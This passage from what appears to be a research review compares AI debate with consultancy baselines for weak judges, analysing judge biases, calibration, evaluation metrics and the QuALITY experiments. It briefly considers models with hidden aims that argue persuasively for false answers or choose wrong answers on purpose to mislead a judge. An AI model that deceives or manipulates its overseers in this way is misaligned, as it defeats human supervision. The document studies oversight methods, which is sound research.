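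Both explanations can be true of the same judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests them separately by asking judges to compare an answer with an expanded version that is no better, and a complete answer with a truncated one. Three of the five judges tended to prefer the expanded version, but they picked the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. A Claude model slightly preferred the original to the expanded version and picked the complete answer 96% of the time. A similar test for debate would pad one side's argument without adding evidence and count how many verdicts change.

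An extra hundred words could raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on whether the debaters use them for quotations or argument. Khan and colleagues compared debates containing only quotations, only free argument, or both. Their model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with argument alone.

A fixed word budget avoids much of the problem with regression because it doesn't subtract anything from the verdict. A debater with ten good quotations can still use the best three, so better evidence remains an advantage. The comparison then shows which protocol makes the judge more accurate for a given amount of reading, which is fair when the judge's time is the main constraint.

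However, the result may not hold at other length limits. In the navigator example, quoting her remark about quarantine takes one line, but explaining that she was talking about another crew takes several. A tight limit could therefore favour the wrong side and make debate look less effective than it could be. Running both protocols at two or three limits would show whether debate's lead depends on the limit. The limits also need to apply during debaters' training, since critics can learn to win by writing more.

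### Self-preference and copies of one model

Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own model's text, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may simply be better. To control for this, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Across 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference than the weaker ones, and sometimes showed more. But the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when rating the same answer, so some of the pairs treated as equal in quality probably weren't.

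Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. On questions the judge itself had answered wrongly, they compared how often it voted for its own wrong answer and for another model's wrong answer. On average, this removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On QuALITY, two of three judges favoured their own wrong answers less than those of other models, while Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own by 6.5 points. Some larger biases remained on other tests, such as 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge. Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in the one model that judged its own summaries, although the summaries were matched for length and the test could have missed a small effect.

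Even a strong self-preference largely cancels when copies of one model debate each other. Suppose the judge adds *h* to the strength of any argument its own model wrote, and let *v* be the strength of each argument without that bonus. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then

(*v*<sub>correct</sub> + *h*) − (*v*<sub>wrong</sub> + *h*) = *v*<sub>correct</sub> − *v*<sub>wrong</sub>

Self-preference may not cancel out completely. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that it depends partly on an answer's style, and a model may write less naturally when it defends something false. Self-preference would then slightly favor the correct side.

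When the judge's own model debates a different model, only that model benefits from the judge's self-preference. As with position bias, this mostly pulls accuracy towards 50% if each model defends the correct answer half the time, and inflates accuracy if the judge's own model always defends it.

Ratings from tournaments between different models are more vulnerable to judges favouring their own model. Across the judges Khan and colleagues used, a GPT-4-Turbo debater was rated 141 and a Claude 2.1 debater 79. That gap corresponds to a win rate of only 59% for GPT-4-Turbo, which a modest self-preference (*h* of about 0.36) could produce even if the two were equally skilled. Changing the judge altered some rankings, but they saw no clear sign that judges favoured their own model. Their accuracy figures come from debates between copies of the same model, so self-preference could change which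 debaters look most skilled without changing how accurate the judge was with each.

In consultancy, there is no second copy of the judge to cancel the bonus. Suppose a judge without self-preference agrees with consultants 73% of the time when they are right and 27% of the time when they are wrong, for an accuracy of 73%. If the consultant is a copy of the judge and *h* = 1, those rates rise to 88% and 50%, and accuracy falls to 69%. The same bias would leave accuracy unchanged in a debate between copies, so self-preference alone would give debate a 4-point advantage. Using a judge from an unrelated model family would reduce this problem.

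## Calibrated probabilities and fairer consultancy baselines

A judge may side too readily with a lone consultant because of self-preference, or simply because nobody has argued for the other answer. Looking at the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts helps to estimate how much this lowers accuracy. Accuracy can fall a lot if those probabilities lean towards the consultant, but it doesn't change if they are only too extreme in both directions.

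### Overconfident judges

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about four in five should be correct. A common summary is the Brier score, which compares the probability *p* that the judge gives an answer with the outcome *y* (1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't):

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a judge that always assigns 50% confidence scores 0.25. A judge that is right on 76% of questions but always assigns 99% confidence to its verdicts scores 0.235, which is hardly better. If it gave the same verdicts with 76% confidence, it would score 0.182.

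The Brier score also falls when a judge becomes more accurate, so a lower score isn't proof of better calibration. Khan and colleagues describe their human judges as better calibrated after debate, citing lower Brier scores. But those judges were more accurate with debate (88%) than with consultancy (78%). Two perfectly calibrated judges with these accuracies, each reporting the same confidence every time, would score 0.106 and 0.172. A calibration plot is a better check, since it groups verdicts by stated confidence and shows what share of each group was right.

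Khan and colleagues checked the calibration of their model judges using the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo assigned to the letters A and B after reading the same transcripts as the human judges. The model was overconfident in both debate and consultancy, with or without questions from a judge, whereas people judging debates were underconfident. The model was better calibrated on debates in which a person had asked questions, probably because it could read what that person wrote.

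Khan and colleagues also dropped the least confident verdicts and measured accuracy on the rest. Debate stayed more accurate than consultancy at every cut-off, but accuracy wasn't high even among the model's most confident verdicts. They attributed this to overconfidence, especially in consultancy. Overconfidence can't fully explain it, however, because making every probability less extreme would keep the verdicts in the same order of confidence, and the same ones would survive each cut-off. The model's confidence must also have been a poor guide to which verdicts were correct.

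### Why agreement bias changes verdicts

The usual correction for overconfidence divides the judge's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 3, a probability of 98% becomes 79%, and 2% becomes 21%. No probability crosses 50%, so no verdict changes. Even severe symmetric overconfidence therefore can't explain any of debate's lead in judge accuracy. Such overconfidence matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for instance as a training reward.

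Agreement bias needs a different correction. Suppose a judge gives the consultant's answer a probability of 75% when the consultant is right and 60% when it is wrong. The judge can tell the two cases apart, but it agrees with the consultant in both and scores 50%. Dividing the log-odds brings both probabilities closer to 50%, but the judge still agrees in both cases. Subtracting 0.75 from the log-odds of the consultant's answer in effect raises the threshold for agreeing. The probabilities become 59% and 41%, so the judge is right in both cases.

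Let *r* and *w* be the shares of right and wrong consultants that the judge agrees with (*a* and *b* in the earlier accuracy formula). Accuracy in assigned consultancy depends only on the gap between them, so a bias that raised both equally would not change it. A strong bias eventually narrows the gap and lowers accuracy, because once *r* is close to 100%, further agreement mostly adds to *w*.

A high agreement rate limits the judge's accuracy. Half of the consultants are right, so a judge that agrees with 72% of them must endorse a wrong answer in at least 22% of cases and can't score above 78%, however well it reads the evidence. At an agreement rate of 90%, the maximum is 60%.

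In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen and two co-authors found that an untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even before they had trained the consultant to persuade it. They add that the judge Khan and colleagues used agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

### A judge tuned on human verdicts

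Arnesen and colleagues wanted a tougher baseline, in which the judge treats a consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong. They also needed usable probabilities, because the judge's confidence would be the reward for training debaters. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to write down a probability, its answers were overconfident and clustered at the extremes.

They therefore fine-tuned the model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Each transcript came with a human judge's verdict and confidence, from 50% to 100%. The training taught the model to write its confidence as text, but the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name were the best calibrated. On transcripts held back from training, the fine-tuned model was a more accurate and better calibrated judge than the original in both debate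 and consultancy.

The training labels were human verdicts, about 10% of which may have been wrong. This is closer to real supervision than training on an answer key, which would not exist for questions that nobody can check. Khan and colleagues used an answer key when they tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from debates between people. The model's accuracy rose when they trained it to give only the correct letter, but fell when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

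One shortcut may have affected the consultancy baseline. For consultancies from Khan and colleagues, the tuned judge saw only the first round of speeches, but its label was the verdict a person gave after the third. Arnesen and colleagues argue that this loses little because extra rounds had not made judges more accurate. That is true of debate, but Khan and colleagues found that judges did become more accurate with more rounds of consultancy.

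Tuning also didn't bring the agreement rate to 50% for every consultant. The tuned judge agreed with a lightly trained Llama 3 8B consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained version about half the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge agreed less with the weaker consultant because the judge had been trained on human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants. A threshold that suits one consultant may therefore be wrong for another, so experimenters need to recheck the agreement rate whenever the consultant changes.

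### How large a gain needs no rebuttal

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, gives a way to estimate how much agreement bias lowers a judge's accuracy. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any debate experiment.

Suppose each one-sided case leaves the judge with an impression of its strength. Impressions vary from case to case along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They average ½ for cases that defend a correct answer and −½ for cases that defend a wrong one. The distance between the two averages is the judge's sensitivity, *d′*, which here equals 1. The judge agrees with the consultant when the impression exceeds a threshold *c*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

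*r* = Φ(½ − *c*) and *w* = Φ(−½ − *c*)

The table shows what happens as the threshold moves and the sensitivity stays at 1.

| Overall agreement rate | Agrees with right consultants (*r*) | Agrees with wrong consultants (*w*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 53.7% | 18.3% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 72% | 87.7% | 56.3% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 82.6% | 57.4% |

A neutral judge, which agrees half the time, reaches 69.1% accuracy. A judge that agrees 72% of the time reaches 65.7%, although it is equally good at evaluating the evidence. Too much suspicion also lowers accuracy, but only by 1.4 points for a judge that agrees 36% of the time.

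The judge could instead read a separately written case for each answer and pick the one that seems stronger. The difference between the two impressions then averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%. The threshold no longer matters, because any general inclination to agree benefits both cases equally.

Moving from the agreeable judge to this comparison raises accuracy by 10.3 points. About 3.4 of these come from removing the agreement bias, and 6.9 come from hearing the second case, which a judge can do without a debate. Neither consultant has answered the other, so an experiment that compared debate with assigned consultancy could find a ten-point lead for debate even if the debaters' rebuttals did not improve accuracy.

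The 76.0% figure assumes that the judge's impressions of the two cases vary independently on the same question. If their correlation is *ρ*, accuracy becomes Φ(1/√(2(1 − *ρ*))). The correlation is positive when the judge finds almost any argument about certain stories convincing. Comparing the two cases cancels this shared effect, and accuracy rises to 84.1% at *ρ* = 0.5. A judge that already believes one of the answers will overrate the case for it and underrate the case against it, which makes the correlation negative. Accuracy is then 71.8% at *ρ* = −0.5 and 69.1% at *ρ* = −1, the same as the neutral judge's accuracy with only one case.

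In Fleming's rerun of the Khan experiment, the judge agreed with 39 of 40 right consultants and 27 of 40 wrong ones, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.5. By the same arithmetic, a neutral judge with that sensitivity would score 77% instead of the actual 65%. If it could compare two independent cases, it would score 86%, slightly more than the 82.5% that the judge scored with debate. The sample is tiny, and one more disagreement with a right consultant would lower the two estimates to 72% and 80%. Still, agreement bias and the lack of a second case could plausibly account for most or all of debate's lead in that run.

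### Versions of consultancy and what they isolate

Experimenters can test these explanations by changing who chooses the answer and how many cases the judge reads.

| Version | Who chooses the answer | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | The experimenter, with each answer assigned half the time | One case |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | One case |
| Ensembled consultancy | The experimenter, with one consultant for each answer | Each case in a separate session, after which the experimenter averages the judge's probabilities |
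| Double consultancy | The experimenter, with one consultant for each answer | Both cases together |

Arnesen and colleagues introduced the ensembled and double versions of consultancy as stronger baselines. Comparing ensembled with assigned consultancy shows how much the judge gains when both cases count towards a single verdict. The averaged probability favours the correct answer whenever the judge agreed more strongly with the right consultant than with the wrong one. In the illustrative model, that happens 76.0% of the time at any threshold.

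This works only with probabilities. With only verdicts, a judge that agrees with both consultants produces a tie. Counting each tie as half a correct answer gives the same score as assigned consultancy, so the agreement bias remains.

Double consultancy, unlike the ensembled version, lets the judge compare the arguments directly and notice, for example, that two quotations come from the same scene. But one case has to come first, which brings back position bias and makes order swapping necessary. Swapping is easy because neither case replies to the other.

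The only thing debate adds to double consultancy is that each side can see and answer the other's arguments. In the setup used by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge reads four speeches under either protocol, so the amount of text is similar too. This makes double consultancy the best baseline for measuring what rebuttal contributes, and in their experiment it came within two points of debate. However, they had trained the consultants to persuade a judge on their own and the debaters to beat an opponent, so part of any gap between the protocols could come from this difference in training.

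Elasky and colleagues use the name "double consultancy" for a different baseline, which adds a second, independent consultant to open consultancy so that it uses more computing power. They don't assign the consultants opposing answers, so both may well defend the same one. This baseline tests whether debate's advantage comes from the extra computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge hears both sides.

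### Open consultancy and deference

Accuracy has a different meaning when the consultant chooses its own answer. Suppose the consultant is right on a share *q* of the questions. On those questions the judge is correct when it agrees, which happens at rate *r*. On the others it is correct when it disagrees, at rate 1 − *w*. Overall,

accuracy = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*)

With *q* = ½, this is the formula for assigned consultancy. A judge that always agrees has *r* = *w* = 1 and scores *q*.

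To do better than pure deference, a judge must reject more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose the consultant is right 90% of the time, and the judge agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects an average of 4 of the 10 wrong ones and 4.5 of the 90 right ones. Its accuracy is therefore 89.5%, slightly below the 90% it would get by always agreeing with the consultant.

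The signal detection example shows the same problem. With a sensitivity of 1 and a consultant that is right 90% of the time, a neutral judge scores 69.1%. A judge using the best possible threshold scores 90.1%, but agrees with more than 99% of the consultant's right answers and about 96% of its wrong ones. High accuracy in open consultancy may therefore reflect the consultant's accuracy much more than the judge's skill.

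Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make this point with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. In their tests on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore outscore most protocols with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight.

Deference to the model is still a useful baseline when the aim is to maximize accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and told them that the model was usually, but not always, correct. They then tested whether people who had talked to the model were more accurate than the model alone.

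But beating the bar doesn't prove that people can spot a model's mistakes. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they went beyond one turn of conversation. Some of the benefit could come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Someone who knows a fifth of the answers and trusts a 75%-accurate model on the rest would score 80% without evaluating any arguments.

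### The dispute over assigned consultancy

Assigned consultancy remains a standard baseline, and Carro and colleagues used it in their October 2026 study. Kenton and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, defend it as a worst case of learning from human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A model's choice of answer may then carry no information about the truth, and assigning the model each answer half the time simulates this.

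The simulation is only partly a worst case. A model that deliberately chose wrong answers would do more damage than one that is right half the time, lowering the agreeable judge's accuracy in the example from 65.7% to 43.7%. But a model that usually chooses the right answer is closer to current systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI often has the structure of consultancy, since a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In everyday use, though, the model chooses its own answer, so open consultancy is the closer match.

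Fabien Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use the open version as the baseline instead. In his proposal, the consultant picks a side and defends it during training, and its reward is the probability that a non-expert assigns to that side. After training, the user takes the consultant's choice as the final answer. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a model with hidden aims should learn to choose it, because that earns more reward.

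Roger also described cases in which trained open consultancy would beat debate. In one, correct arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions are very noisy. A debate depends on one noisy comparison, so the judge is right only a little more than half the time. A trained consultant that can't predict the noise will always pick the side with the better average, which is always the correct one. In another case, the answer depends on a long calculation. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation honestly, whereas an open consultant can do it first and then choose a side. Roger gave a 70% probability that trained open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY.

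Roger's first example assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Akbir Khan objected that much of debate's benefit comes from this comparison. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge might accept either one alone. If the false argument is sometimes more convincing, a model with hidden aims would exploit every such case under open consultancy. Roger replied that how often this happens, and on which tasks, is an empirical question.

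In another reply, a researcher who had worked on the early consultancy experiments defended the even split as a measuring device. If a model is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which makes it hard to see what supervision adds. Starting every protocol from even odds makes the information gained easier to compare. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which the model's own choice of answer also counts. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people working on debate, but not as the best alternative to it.

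This defence is convincing only for the narrow question of how much a judge learns from each protocol when it starts with no information. It doesn't show that debate is the best way to use an untrusted model, and it doesn't remove the agreement bias, which can lower the score of a judge that starts from even odds. Double consultancy keeps the even odds and removes that bias, so it measures this learning better than assigned consultancy does.

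Later experiments have used the term "open consultancy" more loosely. Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer but didn't train it to be convincing, and their judge still made the final decision. In a discussion of that work, Roger noted that he had suggested training the consultant and then trusting it. Recchia and colleagues also used an untrained consultant, and they agree that training would make the baseline harder to beat. Debate's gains over the untrained version therefore don't show that it would beat the baseline Roger proposed.

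Allowing the judge to ask questions may weaken consultancy further. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge either a single argument or consultancies in which it could question the consultant. They measured the score a model earns for arguing the truth minus the score it earns for arguing a falsehood, with a maximum of 2. This difference was 1.23 with a single argument but between 0.28 and 0.37 with questions. They concluded that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests with a different judge, so the earlier result may be specific to its setup. That result is still a reason to include a consultancy without questions.

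### Measures that don't reward deference

Plain accuracy rewards deference when consultants are usually right, so researchers have turned to other measures. These can be defined from the number of right answers the judge accepts (true positives, TP) and rejects (false negatives, FN), and the number of wrong answers it accepts (false positives, FP) and rejects (true negatives, TN).

Youden's J is the difference between the two agreement rates:

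J = *r* − *w* = TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN)

Balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ × J, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, and in assigned consultancy it equals judge accuracy. If a model in training earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its answer, J is the rate at which right answers earn the reward minus the rate at which wrong answers do.

Macro-F1 is the mean of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers:

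macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of right answers varied between their settings and consultancy made judges more likely to agree. Both are good reasons to avoid plain accuracy, but macro-F1 doesn't fully solve either problem.

The Matthews correlation is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

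(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It also equals J × √[*q*(1 − *q*) / (*A*(1 − *A*))], where *A* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Like J, it is zero for a judge that guesses.

These measures all depend on the judge's threshold. The next table applies them to the illustrative judge with a sensitivity of 1 and to judges that guess, with half of the answers right. The last column shows the area under the ROC curve, which plots *r* against *w* at every threshold, so the area doesn't depend on the one the judge uses.

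| Judge | Accuracy | Youden's J | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 1, agrees 50% of the time | 69.1% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity 1, agrees 72% of the time | 65.7% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Guesses, agrees 50% of the time | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Guesses, agrees 90% of the time | 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

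The two guessing judges show how serious Julian Michael's objection to Elasky and colleagues' use of macro-F1 could be. Splitting guesses more evenly could by itself raise macro-F1 by nearly 10 points, while J and the Matthews correlation would stay at zero. But for a judge with some ability, J and the Matthews correlation also improve when the threshold becomes more neutral, so a higher J under debate doesn't prove that the judge has become better at reading evidence.

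J depends on the judge's threshold but not on the share of right answers, as long as the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers stay fixed. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5 on any mix. Its Matthews correlation is 0.52 when half of the answers are right and 0.42 when 90% are.

Macro-F1 also changes with the mix, which can alter which judge scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for rule violations in a set where 8.3% of the items are violations. The first judge finds 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the other items, while the second finds 57% and clears 92%. The first scores higher on J (0.61 to 0.49), but the second scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68) and plain accuracy (90% to 85%).

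The area under the ROC curve is also the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen right case above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is why it matches the 76.0% for comparing two independent cases in the earlier example. An experimenter who has recorded the judge's probabilities in assigned consultancy can therefore use it to forecast roughly how well the judge would do with both cases, before generating any new transcripts. The forecast is rough because the two cases for a real question may be correlated. Collot and colleagues recommend using the probabilities to choose the threshold that gives the highest J. They advise setting it on separate labelled data, since a threshold chosen on the test questions would make the judge look better than it is.

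## Model judges who cannot see the source text

The best-known result in favour of debate comes from the QuALITY experiment by Khan and colleagues. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge, which couldn't see the stories, picked the correct answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. The same model scored about 92% when it could read the story.

### The experiment and its sample sizes

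GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the arguments. For each speech, Khan and colleagues used a selection method called best-of-16.

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its argument, and the quote checker labels the quotations in each.
2. The program puts each version into the transcript opposite a dummy reply, which merely asserts that the other answer is better.
3. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which can't see the story, gives the probability that it would pick the debater's answer.
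4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

The consultants' arguments also went through best-of-16 selection. The same model selected the arguments and judged them, so every speech had in effect been tested on the judge beforehand. Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B also served as judges.

The chart comparing model judges with people uses 47 questions, because a person could see each story only once. A larger run, for models only, used 400. The paper doesn't always make clear which set a number comes from. For instance, it gives more exact scores of 75.6% for debate and 92.5% for the judge with the story without naming the set. These probably come from the larger set. With two readings per question, 400 questions give 800 verdicts, and 605 and 740 correct verdicts round to those scores. The 47 questions give 94 verdicts, and the closest possible scores round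 to 75.5% and 92.6%. The 54% and 48% probably come from the smaller set, since they appear beside the human results.

The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for both sample sizes.

| Condition | Accuracy | Standard error with 47 questions | Standard error with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the story | 92.5% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Debate | 76% | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Consultancy | 54% | 7.3 | 2.5 |
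| Naive judging | 48% | 7.3 | 2.5 |

These errors are calculated as if each question gave a single right-or-wrong result. Averaging two readings makes the true errors a little smaller, but having up to five questions share a story in the larger set makes the errors there a little larger.

A 22-point lead for debate over consultancy has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 41 points on 47 questions, but the interval would be about 16 to 28 points on 400. The larger run is therefore much better evidence, and in that run debate beat consultancy with every judge. On the smaller set, debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly, and it was unclear whether it helped GPT-3.5-Turbo.

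The larger run also supports the naive score. Khan and colleagues report that debate closed 60% of the gap between naive judging and a judge with the story. If that figure refers to GPT-4-Turbo, its scores of 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the story imply a naive score of about 50%.

### Which biases the study controlled

| Possible distortion | Control applied | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Both orders of the same debate, averaged | Errors caused by the bias still lower the score |
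| Transcript length | At most 900 words under either protocol | Up to 900 words for the consultant's answer, but 450 for each debater's |
| Uneven assignment | Consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often | Nothing substantial |
| Self-preference | Copies of one model debated each other | GPT-4-Turbo judged a GPT-4-Turbo consultant |
| Agreement bias | None beyond balanced assignment | No neutral threshold and no double consultancy |
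| Questions from the judge | None | A model questioned the consultant but not the debaters in the main comparison |

The questions could have raised or lowered consultancy accuracy. Debate accuracy fell for every judge when a model questioned the debaters too. But consultancy accuracy rose with the number of rounds, and each extra round added a question.

Khan and colleagues found that consultants became less persuasive as the rounds went on, whether they were right or wrong, and suggest that the questioning made the judge less deferential. Because the judge became more accurate as it agreed less with both, it probably had an agreement bias to begin with.

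### How much of the lead over consultancy the missing controls explain

The signal detection model from the discussion of consultancy baselines can give a rough estimate. A score of 54% means that the judge agreed with right consultants only 8 points more often than with wrong ones. The estimate also requires the judge's overall agreement rate, which Arnesen and colleagues put above 90% for the strongest consultants in this study. The table includes lower rates for comparison. The estimate assumes that the judge's impressions of the two cases vary independently.

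| Overall agreement rate | Accuracy with a neutral threshold | Accuracy with both cases | Part of the 22-point lead explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 54.7% | 56.7% | 2.7 points |
| 80% | 55.7% | 58.1% | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 59.4% | 63.1% | 9.1 points |
| 95% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 21.7 points |

At a 90% agreement rate, the missing controls account for about 9 points, 5.4 from the threshold and 3.7 from the second case. Self-preference and the consultant's extra words don't need separate deductions if they only make the judge more agreeable, because the neutral threshold already removes that effect.

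This estimate is fragile. At the same agreement rate, the judge would score 53% with both cases if the true consultancy score were 51% instead of 54%, and 74% if it were 57%. With 47 questions, an error of 3 points in either direction would not be surprising. The estimate also assumes that the two impressions are independent. At a 90% agreement rate, a correlation of about 0.77 between them would be enough to explain the whole lead.

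The experiment on the number of rounds is a more direct check. Simultaneous debaters write their first speeches without seeing each other's, so a debate that stops after one round is effectively double consultancy. As noted in the discussion of length, extra rounds didn't make judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' study. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

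So most, and perhaps all, of the 22-point lead existed before any rebuttals. The comparison with double consultancy is imperfect, because a debater who expects an opponent may write more carefully. Still, the judge did better with debate than with consultancy on QuALITY because it heard a case for each answer, and the early lead is hard to reconcile with the idea that cross-examination made the difference.

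In contrast, the model that selected the arguments rated those for the wrong side as less convincing in later rounds and those for the right side as more convincing. That would fit a debate in which rebuttals gradually expose the wrong answer. But this model read each candidate argument opposite a dummy reply, and the improvement did not make the final verdicts more accurate.

### Quotations and argument in the lead over naive judging

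The 28-point lead over naive judging is harder to attribute to presentation. The naive judge scored at chance. Because order was balanced and copies of one model argued both sides, a general preference for a position or style couldn't raise accuracy much above 50%, so the debate judge must have responded to something correlated with the correct answer.

Debate may help judges who cannot see the story simply by showing them some of its text. A naive judge gets no quotations, while a debate judge gets several from each side. Any accuracy gain over naive judging therefore combines the effect of the quotations with the effect of the arguments about them. Elasky and colleagues likewise attribute debate's success on hidden-text tasks to the passage evidence it gives the judge.

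Khan and colleagues tried to separate the two with the comparison mentioned earlier. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and the same was true in consultancy. Without quotations, the wrong side could lie more easily, but adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy considerably. Khan and colleagues used both in the main experiment because people would find the combination more natural to read.

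On these figures, evidence accounts for the whole gain over naive judging, and the debaters' surrounding prose offsets part of it. The navigator's remark about quarantine, for example, is weak evidence on its own, but it can mislead the judge when a debater adds two fluent sentences claiming that it reveals her motive.

The contest could still be useful, even in the quotations-only version, because opposing debaters chose the passages. Each had a reason to find the line that would hurt the other side, which a neutral search tool might have missed. There is no baseline in which the judge reads passages chosen by one model with no side to defend, up to the same word limit. If that judge also scored 76% or more, a single model could find equally useful passages with less computation than a debate.

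Kenton and colleagues interpret the ablation similarly. They see quote verification as the main source of accuracy on QuALITY, and doubt that people supervising much stronger AI systems would have such a convenient tool. Since extra rounds didn't help either, they suspect the task gives little reward for exposing flaws in an opponent's answer.

Consultancy beats naive judging by only 6 points, which is well within the sampling error on 47 questions and would be less than two standard errors even on 400. Access to quotations doesn't help judges much if a single persuasive adviser chooses them all.

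### The same comparison with other models and texts

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They sampled 128 questions from each of three tasks in which the judge could not see the source text.

- For QuALITY, they drew on the same 400 questions as the earlier study, so this part tests new models more than new material.
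- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The articles are short, and a judge may know the answer without them.
- GPQA-extractive uses very hard science questions. The debaters can read an expert's explanation of the correct answer, and the judge can't.

The design of the last task favours the debater defending the correct answer, because the opponent has to find supporting quotations in a text written to explain why that answer is right. Good accuracy on this task is therefore little indication of how debate would work with a source that contains evidence for both sides.

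The three stronger judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or naive judging across these tasks. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than with no help. Every judge was most accurate when it could read the article. The paper presents the accuracies in charts rather than tables, so the size of the gains is harder to compare than their direction. For a judge with accuracy near 75%, the standard error would be about 3.8 percentage points on one task and 2.2 on all three together.

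This replicates the direction of the original result with different debaters and mostly different judges. It also helps show whether differences in length explain debate's advantage. Kenton and colleagues asked debaters and consultants to stay within 150 words per turn, which gave the debate judge twice the total allowance of text. Khan and colleagues had equalised the total instead, which gave each debater half the allowance of a consultant. Debate came out ahead both ways, so neither mismatch is likely to be the whole explanation.

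The method of selecting arguments also differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared four candidate speeches and chose the most persuasive, so the arguments were not tuned to the weaker judges' preferences. Using four candidates instead of one made little difference to accuracy. Debate's lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on the heavy optimisation that probably made the original consultants so persuasive.

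But the new experiments also used assigned consultancy, and the result changed when the consultant could choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues compared consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the consultant's own choice with debates in which one side defended its preferred answer. The consultant's own choice was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions. Judges were more accurate with this open consultancy than with open debate.

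Much of that accuracy came from judges deferring to the consultant, since a judge that always agreed would have scored 88%. Judges caught the stronger model's wrong answers far more often in debate than in open consultancy. But they also rejected more of its right answers, and because it was usually right, this lowered accuracy more than catching errors raised it. Debate is therefore better here for catching errors, while open consultancy gets more answers right when the model is usually correct.

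### Why persuasive debaters help and persuasive consultants hurt

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were. They built 20 debaters from four models, with different amounts of best-of-N selection and criticism, and rated them in a tournament on 291 questions. They then had copies of each debater argue with each other on the 400 separate questions. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, but less accurate with consultants who convinced them more often.

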